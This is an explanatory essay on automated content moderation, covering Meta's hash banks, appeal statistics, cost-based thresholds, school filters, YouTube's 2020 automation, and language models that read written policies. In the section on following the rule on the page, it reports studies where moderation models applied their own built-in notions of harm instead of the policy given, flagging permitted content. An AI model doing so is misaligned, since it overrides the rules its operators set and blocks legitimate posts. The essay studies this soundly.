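Alongside classifiers, which judge each picture afresh, Meta uses "Media Matching Service banks" to repeat earlier decisions. The banks store pictures and videos that reviewers have already ruled on. The system converts each into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares other posts with it. Depending on the bank, a match can lead to removal, a warning screen or no action. The system can scan old posts as well as new ones, which might explain the late removal of the self-examination video, though nobody has confirmed this.

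The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which Meta mistakenly added a picture to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground and a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software matched the cartoon to the image in the bank and removed it. Three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it.

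Somebody had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations, and the software had removed every copy it matched. The user appealed, but a reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, which the cartoon hadn't broken either. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) succeeded, yet it stayed in the bank until the Board took the case.

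To guard against bad entries, Meta required two reviewers to agree before a picture went into this kind of bank. Most reviewers could apparently judge the cartoon correctly, since only five in 215 got it wrong on appeal. If two reviewers each had that error rate and erred independently, both would be wrong about once in 1,850 tries. The real risk was probably higher, because reviewers hearing an appeal know that somebody objects. At Meta's scale, even a rare double mistake will sometimes happen. Had a different reviewer judged each copy, perhaps 2% would have come down, but the bank applied a single decision to all of them.

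The run of successful appeals also triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post, but a month later Meta had still not taken the cartoon out of the bank. The Board learned how many copies Meta had removed in total, but Meta barred it from publishing the number. Outsiders know little about Meta's banks in general. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in its comment on the case (CDT, 2022) that Meta also takes part in a database of hashes shared between companies, and that it was unclear whether the bank included those hashes.

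Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams were adopting. The breaker pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, so that reviewers can look again. In the Colombian case, 98% of appeals succeeded, so almost any threshold would have stopped the removals early. Meta added that, for some banks, its teams identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. It refused to publish error rates for the banks because, it said, figures for one part of a larger system would be misleading.

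Meta can also add permitted images to "ignore" banks so that its software takes no action on copies of them. A charity's standard poster of breast cancer symptoms, which supporters share repeatedly, seems an obvious candidate.

### What appeals can measure

Appeals provide error data with little extra work. The people who appeal have the most reason to notice a false positive, and each successful appeal supplies a corrected label for one of the filter's mistakes.

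People who appeal can also explain a purpose that the classifier couldn't see. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta began letting them say why they had posted something. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024, and that eight in ten of the people appealing used the new option. A fifth of those said they had meant to raise awareness, which is over a million claims in a month, and a third said they had been joking. Some of the awareness claims will have been false, since ticking a box is as easy as writing "breast cancer" on a picture, but a reviewer who sees the claim knows what to check.

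Success rates are much harder to interpret. Suppose a platform removes N posts, users appeal against *a* of them, and *s* appeals succeed. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

s / N ≤ share of removals that were wrong ≤ (N − a + s) / N.

With 10,000 removals, 500 appeals and 200 successes, the appeal success rate is 40%, but the share of wrong removals could be anything from 2% to 97%, depending on how many of the 9,500 unappealed removals were wrong. The Colombian figures were unusually informative because every removal concerned the same picture, so if one was wrong they all were.

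For the same reason, appeals are better at exposing a bad entry in a bank than a weakness in a classifier. Complaints about the cartoon accumulated against a single hash. Breast cancer posts are mostly different pictures, so complaints about them look like unrelated errors unless somebody groups them by subject.

Reviewers also get some appeals wrong. Users normally have to exhaust Meta's own process before they can go to the Board, so Meta had presumably rejected or failed to hear appeals over the fifteen posts from 2024. If so, its appeal statistics would have recorded no mistakes in those cases. In a case about a video of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, a classifier's score led to both the removal and the rejection of the appeal, with no human review. An appeal decided this way can't reveal the classifier's errors, just as Perspective couldn't reveal its own when developers used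 it as both filter and grader.

Removal appeals also don't count the forbidden posts that a filter misses, or the permitted ones that people never write. Kim (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24 on a BBC story, describes a survey by the campaign group CensHERship of nearly 200 people who work in women's health. Some of them avoid certain topics or write "seggs" for "sex". Of the respondents, 96% reported some restriction on their content, though people whose content had been restricted were probably more willing to respond.

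The audit that the Board asked for in 2021 would fill part of the gap. Rechecking a random sample of automated removals would estimate their precision, though not recall, and the result would not depend on who complains. But a random sample contains very few examples of a rare exception. If one removal in 200 were a breast cancer post, a sample of 1,000 would include about five. An auditor would need to draw a second sample from removed posts that mention cancer or health. Similarly, someone checking a hazardous-knowledge filter would need to sample clinical and defensive biology separately.

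## How strict to be: library filters, YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025

An audit can measure how many mistakes a platform's filter makes, but how many the platform should accept depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision theory has a simple rule for turning a judgement about that harm into a threshold.

Let p be the probability that an item breaks the policy, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the item was allowed. Leaving it alone costs p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

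p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a platform thinks that missing a threat is four times as bad as removing a harmless post, its threshold for removal is a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. It should remove a post with a 30% chance of being a threat, even though the post is probably harmless. Counting the harm of one wrongful removal as 1, the expected harm is 0.7 if the post is removed and 1.2 if it stays up. If the platform instead thought wrongful removal was four times as bad as missing a threat, the threshold would be 0.8 and the same post would stay up.

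In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) points out that the costs of errors don't have to be monetary, and that only their ratio affects the decision. A platform therefore only has to decide how many harmless posts it would remove to catch one threat, without putting a dollar value on a missed threat.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

The rule assumes that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a violation. A classifier whose scores work like this is called calibrated, and many classifiers aren't.

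One common cause is a training set with far more violations than the real world. If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ the base rate where the filter will run, the scores can be corrected by converting them to odds:

true odds = odds implied by the score × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If a classifier is trained on a set in which half the items are violations and then used where only 0.1% are, its scores need to be corrected for the lower base rate. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1 before the correction and about 0.009 to 1 after it, a probability of less than 1%. An item would need a score of 0.996 to have a 20% chance of breaking the policy. Elkan's version of this correction assumes that only the base rate differs between training and use, which is optimistic for a filter moved from a tidy dataset to the open web.

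Calibration can also be good for one kind of item and very poor for another. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models' confidence in their moderation verdicts with their accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 3 percentage points on harmful items and 73 points on harmless ones, which it often flagged with high confidence. Some models' scores leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a model that reasons before giving a verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Limiting its false positive rate to 1% reduced its recall to about a tenth of what it had been.

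A developer with uncalibrated scores can label a sample and choose the threshold that gives the lowest total penalty on it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared this fitted threshold with the one from the formula, using models that either act on a request or pass it to a person. A wrong action carried ten times the penalty of a review. For a calibrated model, the average penalty per item was 0.248 with the formula's threshold and 0.234 with the fitted one, so the formula did nearly as well without any fitting. For an uncalibrated model, the formula's threshold gave a penalty of 0.99, which fell to 0.79 after the researchers rescaled the scores. The study also advises against the common practice of choosing the threshold with the best F1, because F1 ignores which mistake is worse.

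Fitting the threshold also has a weakness when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, because the result then depends on a few errors in the sample. When one mistake counted 100 times as much as the other, one model's average loss per item on new data was 0.90 with the fitted threshold and 0.59 with the formula. People setting the threshold for a biology classifier may well face a similar ratio.

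### Pornography filters in libraries and schools

The operators in these cases didn't publish how they weighed blocking acceptable content against missing harmful content, but their choices give some indication. The clearest figures come from the United States in 2002. The Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, required schools and libraries to block online pornography or lose federal funds, but it let each decide how restrictive its software should be.

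Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues measured the effect of that decision in a paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They imitated teenagers' searches and collected nearly 4,000 results on health topics and about 500 from searches for pornography. They judged what each page contained, then checked which pages the filters blocked at different settings. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that the filters came from six companies and that the setting mattered more than the brand.

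| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Going from the least restrictive setting to the intermediate one blocked 3 more pages of pornography in every hundred, and 3.6 more health pages. The next step blocked one more page of pornography and 19 more health pages. If the two kinds of page were equally common, only one in 20 of the extra pages blocked would be pornography, and the strictest setting would make sense only for someone who thought that one page of pornography did more harm than losing 19 pages about health. If health pages were ten times as common, the number would be 190. (The figures are rounded, so the true gain in blocked pornography could be close to zero or nearly two points.)

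The filters also blocked some topics more often than the averages suggest. Even the least restrictive setting blocked about one in ten of the non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", and the intermediate setting blocked 20% to 27%. At the strictest setting, according to The Advocate (2002), filters blocked about half of sexual health sites. In the study, filters blocked pages including one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

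The settings changed what the products blocked as well as how readily they blocked it. The least restrictive setting blocked only pornography, and stricter settings added other categories. Some of the health pages may therefore have been blocked because a vendor had defined a category broadly, in which case a better classifier would have blocked them too. An administrator who chose "most restrictive" to be safer from pornography also changed the policy, perhaps without knowing it.

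Schools still had reasons to filter strictly. They could be penalized under the law for letting pornography through, but not for blocking a page about contraception. A pupil who finds one health page blocked can also usually open another, whereas a child who has seen a pornographic picture can't forget it at will. This second argument is reasonable if a filter blocks 5% of health pages, but weak if it blocks half the pages on the subject the pupil is looking up. Richardson also pointed out that people without internet access at home, who depend most on public computers, are at higher risk of some of the medical problems they might want to read about.

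The Kaiser Family Foundation, which sponsored the study, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding health research, as long as they were not set to their most restrictive level. But only one of the 20 school districts and library systems surveyed used the least restrictive setting, according to InternetNews' *Study*. Resnick wanted institutions to choose their settings in a "public and open process".

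Another way to deal with false positives is to reduce the harm they do. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*, by Resnick, Derek Hansen and Richardson, suggests easy appeals and quick overrides. When the Supreme Court upheld the library filtering law in 2003, the plurality relied partly on adults being able to ask a librarian to unblock a page. Asking works well for a page about tax, but a teenager is less likely to ask an adult to unblock one about gonorrhoea.

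### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube normally used classifiers to find suspicious videos and human reviewers to decide what to do with them. Every quarter, the reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. In March 2020, the pandemic sent many reviewers home.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the two options the company thought it had. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more forbidden videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos by itself, which YouTube chose to do, knowing that some of those videos would not break its rules. The table shows the results. The figures in the first two columns come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and those for a later quarter, after reviewers had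 returned, come from Google (2022).

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removed | 6.7 | 14.1 | 5.2 |

From the first quarter to the second, appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the usual removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as before, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded, so the additional removals were probably much less accurate than the usual ones. It's impossible to say how much less accurate, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals in each quarter and nobody rechecked the rest. The quarterly counts also don't cover exactly the same videos, since a video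 reinstated in one quarter may have been removed in the one before, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains.

YouTube accepted lower accuracy especially for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. This matches the cost rule, which recommends a lower threshold for recruitment videos than for spam if missing a recruitment video is worse.

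YouTube also reduced the harm a mistake could do. When it removed a video without human review, it gave the uploader no strike unless the software's confidence was very high, and it put extra staff on appeals. Users can lose their whole account through strikes, so withholding strikes made a false positive considerably less harmful, which by the same rule justifies a lower threshold.

It is hard to tell whether viewers were safer. YouTube uses sampling to estimate what share of views go to videos that break its rules. iTnews' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reports that this share was steady at about 1.6 views per thousand over the six quarters to the end of 2020. The extra removals may have prevented a rise that would otherwise have come with fewer reviewers, or they may have mostly hit videos that hardly anyone was watching. Axios' *YouTube removed 11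 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) covers the quarter of the extra removals, when 42% of the removed videos had no views. That figure fits either explanation, because automatic detection is meant to remove videos before anyone sees them.

Facebook faced the same shortage but, in some areas, had the opposite result. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that removals on Facebook and Instagram fell by almost half for child sexual abuse and by 79% for suicide-related content. YouTube was trying to avoid such misses, which are among the worst a platform can make. But Facebook's hate speech removals, which relied more on software, more than doubled to 22.5 million.

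By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users. Tubefilter (2020) adds that Mohan considered people especially necessary for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube had treated over-enforcement as an emergency measure, and later figures suggest that it ended. By 2022 there were half as many removals as in the strict quarter, and the share of views going to forbidden videos had also fallen, to about one in a thousand. Better classifiers may explain much of this, so the figures don't prove that strictness was unnecessary in 2020.

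### Footage of the war in Syria

The appeals YouTube received in 2020 came only from people who were still around to file them. The company had already learned in 2017 that the owners of some of its most valuable videos might not be around to appeal.

Governments were pressing YouTube to remove extremist videos faster, and advertisers had left in March 2017 after finding their adverts beside such videos. That summer YouTube introduced a classifier for violent extremism. Fortune (2018) reports that, by YouTube's own measure, the share of removed extremist videos taken down before they had 10 views rose from 8% in early 2017 to more than half after the classifier was introduced.

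The software also flagged videos made by people documenting the war in Syria. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) says that YouTube shut down the accounts of 900 groups and individuals almost overnight. Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'*, written closer to the event, says dozens of accounts. Orient News, a Syrian opposition outlet, appeared to have lost its whole channel, and for a time so did Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using material posted online.

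Evidence of a war crime often looks like propaganda for it, and sometimes the two are the same file. Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, said that a clip of an attack may be news when a journalist uploads it and glorification when somebody else does. As with the breast cancer posts, the exception depended on why someone posted the material. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, had videos taken down while the same videos stayed up on a US military command's page.

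YouTube said that machines only flagged these videos and that trained people made the decisions. If so, the reviewers were making the mistake too. Middle East Eye appealed the removal of a video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings, and YouTube upheld its decision.

The harm from such a mistake can take years to appear. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former rebel fighter, told a Swedish court that the prisoners he helped execute in 2012 had been sentenced after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, used YouTube videos and Facebook posts to show that the killings took place at most 48 hours after the announcement of the attack in which the rebels captured the prisoners. Sakhanh received a life sentence. If a classifier had removed those videos in 2013, nobody would have known that evidence had been lost. Even so, Attorps said takedowns worried him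 as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen.

The Syrian Archive, which saves copies of such footage, has tried to measure the losses. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that by June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos the archive had saved, or 21%, were no longer online, including videos that their owners deleted. The archive's monthly checks suggested that the takedown rate had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020, according to Taipei Times (2020), which fits YouTube's decision to be stricter about extremism that spring. The archive's parent organisation, Mnemonic, has helped get 650,357 pieces of content reinstated across several platforms, which is better evidence of outright error.

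Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms will remove some content, but wants an independent body to preserve it for investigators. US law already requires something similar for images of child sexual abuse, which platforms must take down, preserve for a time and report. With such an archive, a platform could set a low threshold for removing violent footage without destroying evidence. But the archive would do little for the Syrian channels that wanted the public to see what was happening.

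### Meta's decision to miss more

In January 2025 Meta decided it had been too strict. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

In its announcement *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Even at a million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. Meta had been using software to search for violations of every policy. It would continue to do so for the most serious ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, but for lesser violations it would wait until somebody reported a post. It would also require much more confidence before removing anything.

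The cost rule supports much of Meta's 2025 change. An insult that stays up for a day does less harm than a recruitment video, so the confidence threshold for automatic removal should be higher for the insult. YouTube was also strictest about extremism and child safety in 2020. Although the two companies moved in opposite directions, they largely agreed on which violations were most harmful to miss.

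Waiting for reports also has a drawback, because somebody has to see the abuse first, and that person will often be its target. Hostile posts in a group whose members all approve of them may never be reported.

Meta said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States halved from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, while the amount of forbidden content people saw stayed about the same in most areas. Two categories rose slightly on Facebook: bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the second rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. That rise of roughly a third is not trivial, though it started from a very low level.

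The halving alone doesn't show that Meta's judgement improved, because a company that removes half as much will make half as many mistakes even if its judgement stays the same. Precision is a better measure. Meta's original estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and its Facebook figure for the end of June 2026 was around 91%. By that latest figure, the share of removals that were mistakes has more than halved if the original precision was 80%, but barely changed if it was 90%.

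Meta also loosened its hate speech policy in the same month, so some posts that would have counted as violations in 2024 no longer did. A steady hate speech figure after January 2025 could therefore mean that people saw no more hate speech than before, or that Meta had stopped counting some of what they saw. To separate the effect of the new thresholds from that of the new rules, Meta would have to label a sample of 2025 posts under the 2024 policy.

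## Language models that read the policy themselves

Meta would once have had to train a team of people in its 2024 policy to relabel its 2025 posts under those rules. A platform can now give a language model the old policy along with each post and ask for a verdict. Palla and colleagues call this method "policy-as-prompt", where a prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. If the model applied the old and new policies correctly, judging the same posts under each would show how many verdicts the new rules had changed.

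A conventional classifier is not given the written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier.

### Services that score fixed categories

Several technology companies offer other websites conventional classifiers. Like Perspective, these score text for categories the provider has chosen, such as hate or threats. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table shows results for two of them. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly open abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and insinuation.

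| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Google's service caught nearly all open abuse, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but did much worse on insinuation.

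Some of these failures came from a threshold that was set too high. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

The researchers also compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Naming gay people instead of the dominant group raised the score by 0.24 on average. Jigsaw had reported this fault and published a partial fix years earlier. Sentences about Latino people usually scored slightly lower than otherwise identical sentences about white people, but the services also tended to miss hate speech against Latino people, so the lower scores are not an advantage to them. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained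 too few examples of such hate speech.

Finally, they read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 of the missed ones. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but 6% of Perspective's. For every service, between 6% and 9% of the false positives were replies objecting to hate. The readers disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, and judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

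None of the five services let a website supply its own policy. A site that allowed people to quote abuse in order to condemn it had no way to give the classifier that rule. With policy-as-prompt, the site can state the rule in a sentence of the prompt.

### From GPT-4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) described giving policies to its language model GPT-4 to label content and to find weaknesses in the policies. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours.

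One of the people it thanked was Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's rulebook and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Five months later, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) called the method "quite brittle" in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They wrote that general-purpose models were slow and expensive, and lost track of long instructions. They recommended defining every important term and listing what a category excludes before what it includes. They also recommended putting common or important categories first, because models tended to choose the first category that fit.

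They admitted that policies written this way are tedious to maintain and can be hard for people to read. Their sample policy on hate speech contains the kind of mistake this encourages, because its list of what one category includes ends with an item that, by its own wording, does not belong there.

Meta's Llama Guard, also from 2023, is a model made specifically for moderation that takes a list of safety categories as input and labels posts "safe" or "unsafe" (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). It differs only partly from older classifiers. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups the Llama Guard series with models that learn from a fixed set of categories and are less suited to new policies.

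OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the user and a piece of content, then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download it. OpenAI still used human labels to train Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based the model, rewarding the tool for matching experts' judgements. The labels taught the tool how to apply policies, so they don't become obsolete when a policy changes.

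In OpenAI's main test, a model judged each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 43.2%. These scores understate how often the models judged individual policies correctly. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were ten, a model that judged each correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 46% of the time.

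On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot queries, the larger model had an F1 score of 79.3%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0%. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks.

The other limit it states is the computing power required. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and gives Safety Reasoner only the content they select. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the computing power in some of its launches. This arrangement means a conventional classifier still decides what the policy-reading model sees, and content the classifier misses is never compared with the policy.

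### One round of refinement

OpenAI's 2023 procedure begins with experts labelling a small set of examples. Suppose a forum forbids "attacks on groups", and its experts label 200 posts. They allow a post calling anglers parasites, but the model, given the policy but not their labels, marks it as a violation. When the experts prompt it to explain, it responds that anglers are a group. The policy doesn't define which groups it covers, so the experts add a list of protected characteristics and have the model label all 200 posts again.

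Willner and Chakrabarti report that when a hate speech policy didn't define its protected groups, models often left out groups defined by gender or included hobbyists.

Some disagreements have other causes. The expert may have made a mistake, or the model may have ignored a clear sentence. Rewriting the policy in these cases could make it worse. The model's explanation helps identify the cause but isn't proof. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

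Agreement on the original examples is also no longer good evidence once the experts have rewritten the policy to produce it. They need new examples for the final test, and a small number may not be enough. If the model makes no mistakes on 100 new posts that the policy allows, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be 3%. If 0.1% of posts violate the policy, its precision would then be about 3%, even if it caught every violation.

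The procedure avoids two of the earlier losses. It doesn't rely on stored labels that can become outdated, and a revised definition can apply to the next post. If Meta decided that "tugeges" was no longer a slur, it could change the text that the model reads.

Running a large model on a lot of content can be expensive, so OpenAI suggests using GPT-4's verdicts to train a much smaller one. Enforcement then depends on a labelled training set again, and somebody has to update the labels and retrain the small model after every policy change, although a language model can relabel the examples much faster than people can.

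Reading the policy also doesn't fix a bad definition. A model that followed Facebook's 2017 formula would have agreed with experts who applied it. A model that receives only a tweet lacks the context to tell whether a drag queen is insulting a friend, however well the policy describes that exception. If a platform rents a model, the provider may change it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. The platform can avoid this by downloading a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard and continuing to use the same copy.

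### Following the rule on the page

Language models have built-in standards for what is harmful, and may apply those instead of the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by taking content that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Without any policy, the models called nearly everything safe, so the policy did have some effect on their verdicts. The presence of rules seems to have led them to look for harm without tying the verdict to a particular rule.

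Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order should make no difference. Li and colleagues ran these tests while introducing a competing model, and they tested only small models, so the results are little evidence of how the largest models would perform. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to images by keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

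Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their nine-billion-parameter model, CoPE, on policies that contradict each other, to try to make it read the policy rather than rely on memory. A model that has memorised what hate speech usually looks like will fail when one policy forbids a post and another allows it. The researchers report that CoPE was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm.

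Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on policies with exceptions. They paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three versions of a policy, and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The first version had about 16 rules that could be judged separately. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third expressed similar rules in invented terms, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right.

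| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is strict because one wrong rule makes the whole list count as wrong. If we pool the rules on GPT-5.5's lists with those on the correct lists, only 10.3% appeared on one list but not the other in the first version, and 15.3% in the second. A platform that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule would see fewer errors than the table shows.

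The bottom two rows are more useful to someone building a filter. When exceptions were involved, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole list right, but it did far better when the researchers asked about each rule separately and supplied the relevant context. A builder can split up a policy in the same way, but this means running the model dozens of times per item.

The models' mistakes resembled those of older filters. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own view. Classifiers make the same mistake with people who quote abuse to object to it. Models also wrongly applied exceptions when one phrase resembled the exception's condition, overlooking context that ruled it out. Such a model might well allow pornography with "breast cancer" written across it.

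Language models wrote the test's conversations and policies, and a majority vote of models decided the correct answers, but experts who checked a sample of those answers agreed with more than 90% of them. Scores on exceptions will probably keep rising, because newer models have come out since the test in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 did noticeably better on the two harder versions when it reasoned for longer.

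### How wording changes verdicts

Even when a model uses the policy, its verdicts can depend on how the policy is laid out. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had moderators from a large music platform label 2,115 requests users had typed to create playlists. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the requests using descriptions of categories such as hate and self-harm. They rewrote the descriptions in several ways, trying to keep the meaning the same, and ran each version five times.

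Descriptions with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and wordy ones the lowest. Putting the policy in a different file format, such as JSON or XML, also changed the results. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to the descriptions improved accuracy on average, though not equally for every category. Longer descriptions therefore seem to improve accuracy only when the extra text adds information.

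Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the items to 42% of them. A platform could therefore change the punctuation in its prompt, see no change in accuracy, and start removing different people's posts.

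The experiment used one small model, and larger ones may be steadier. But the researchers also point out that, more generally, a model that misreads a sentence of the policy in its prompt can make the same mistake on every post to which that sentence applies. When a classifier learns the policy from thousands of labels instead, one annotator's misunderstanding has little effect because the others outweigh it.

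They recommend testing several wordings before launch and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without this record, a platform investigating a bad removal may be unable to tell whether the policy, a recent prompt edit or the model caused it.

### What a prompt leaves out

Moderators learn by arguing about difficult posts, hearing appeals and revising their rules as a community changes. Neumann and colleagues think the main problem is that the written policy records only some of what they learn, and that better wording can't solve this. Moderators use the rest of that knowledge when they apply the policy themselves, but a model needs all of it in the prompt.

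Neumann and colleagues are most concerned about communities run by volunteers. Moderators who stop judging posts will gradually lose touch with the disputes from which they used to learn which rules needed changing. The community also gives up some control, because models are designed to put their developer's instructions above a customer's, including the rules a community writes into a prompt. Since a model can't take responsibility for a decision, they want it only to assist people, and want users to be able to contest what it does.

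Their paper presents no new data, and its arguments fit some settings better than others. On a forum where the moderators wrote the rules, replacing them would lose a lot of knowledge. On a large platform, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out, frontline reviewers were mostly forbidden to use discretion. Replacing those reviewers loses much less deliberation, and the refinement procedure may even add some, because experts have to discuss why the model disagreed with them. But those discussions involve the platform's staff, not its users.

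Willner (2026) makes the most forceful case for the method in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. Willner, who co-founded a company with Chakrabarti to sell such a system, argues that older classifiers always lag behind the policy because each policy change requires months of relabelling and retraining, and that letting policy writers change the filter by editing a document gives control to the people who understand the rules.

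Willner built a filter in about an hour to catch requests for AI-made images undressing real people. It covered coded language and several languages, and it did not flag requests for new pictures of fictional characters. It worked well on real examples from the social network X. But Willner had not tried it on a second set of examples and expected it to be less accurate there, so this is better evidence that such a filter can be built quickly than that it is accurate.

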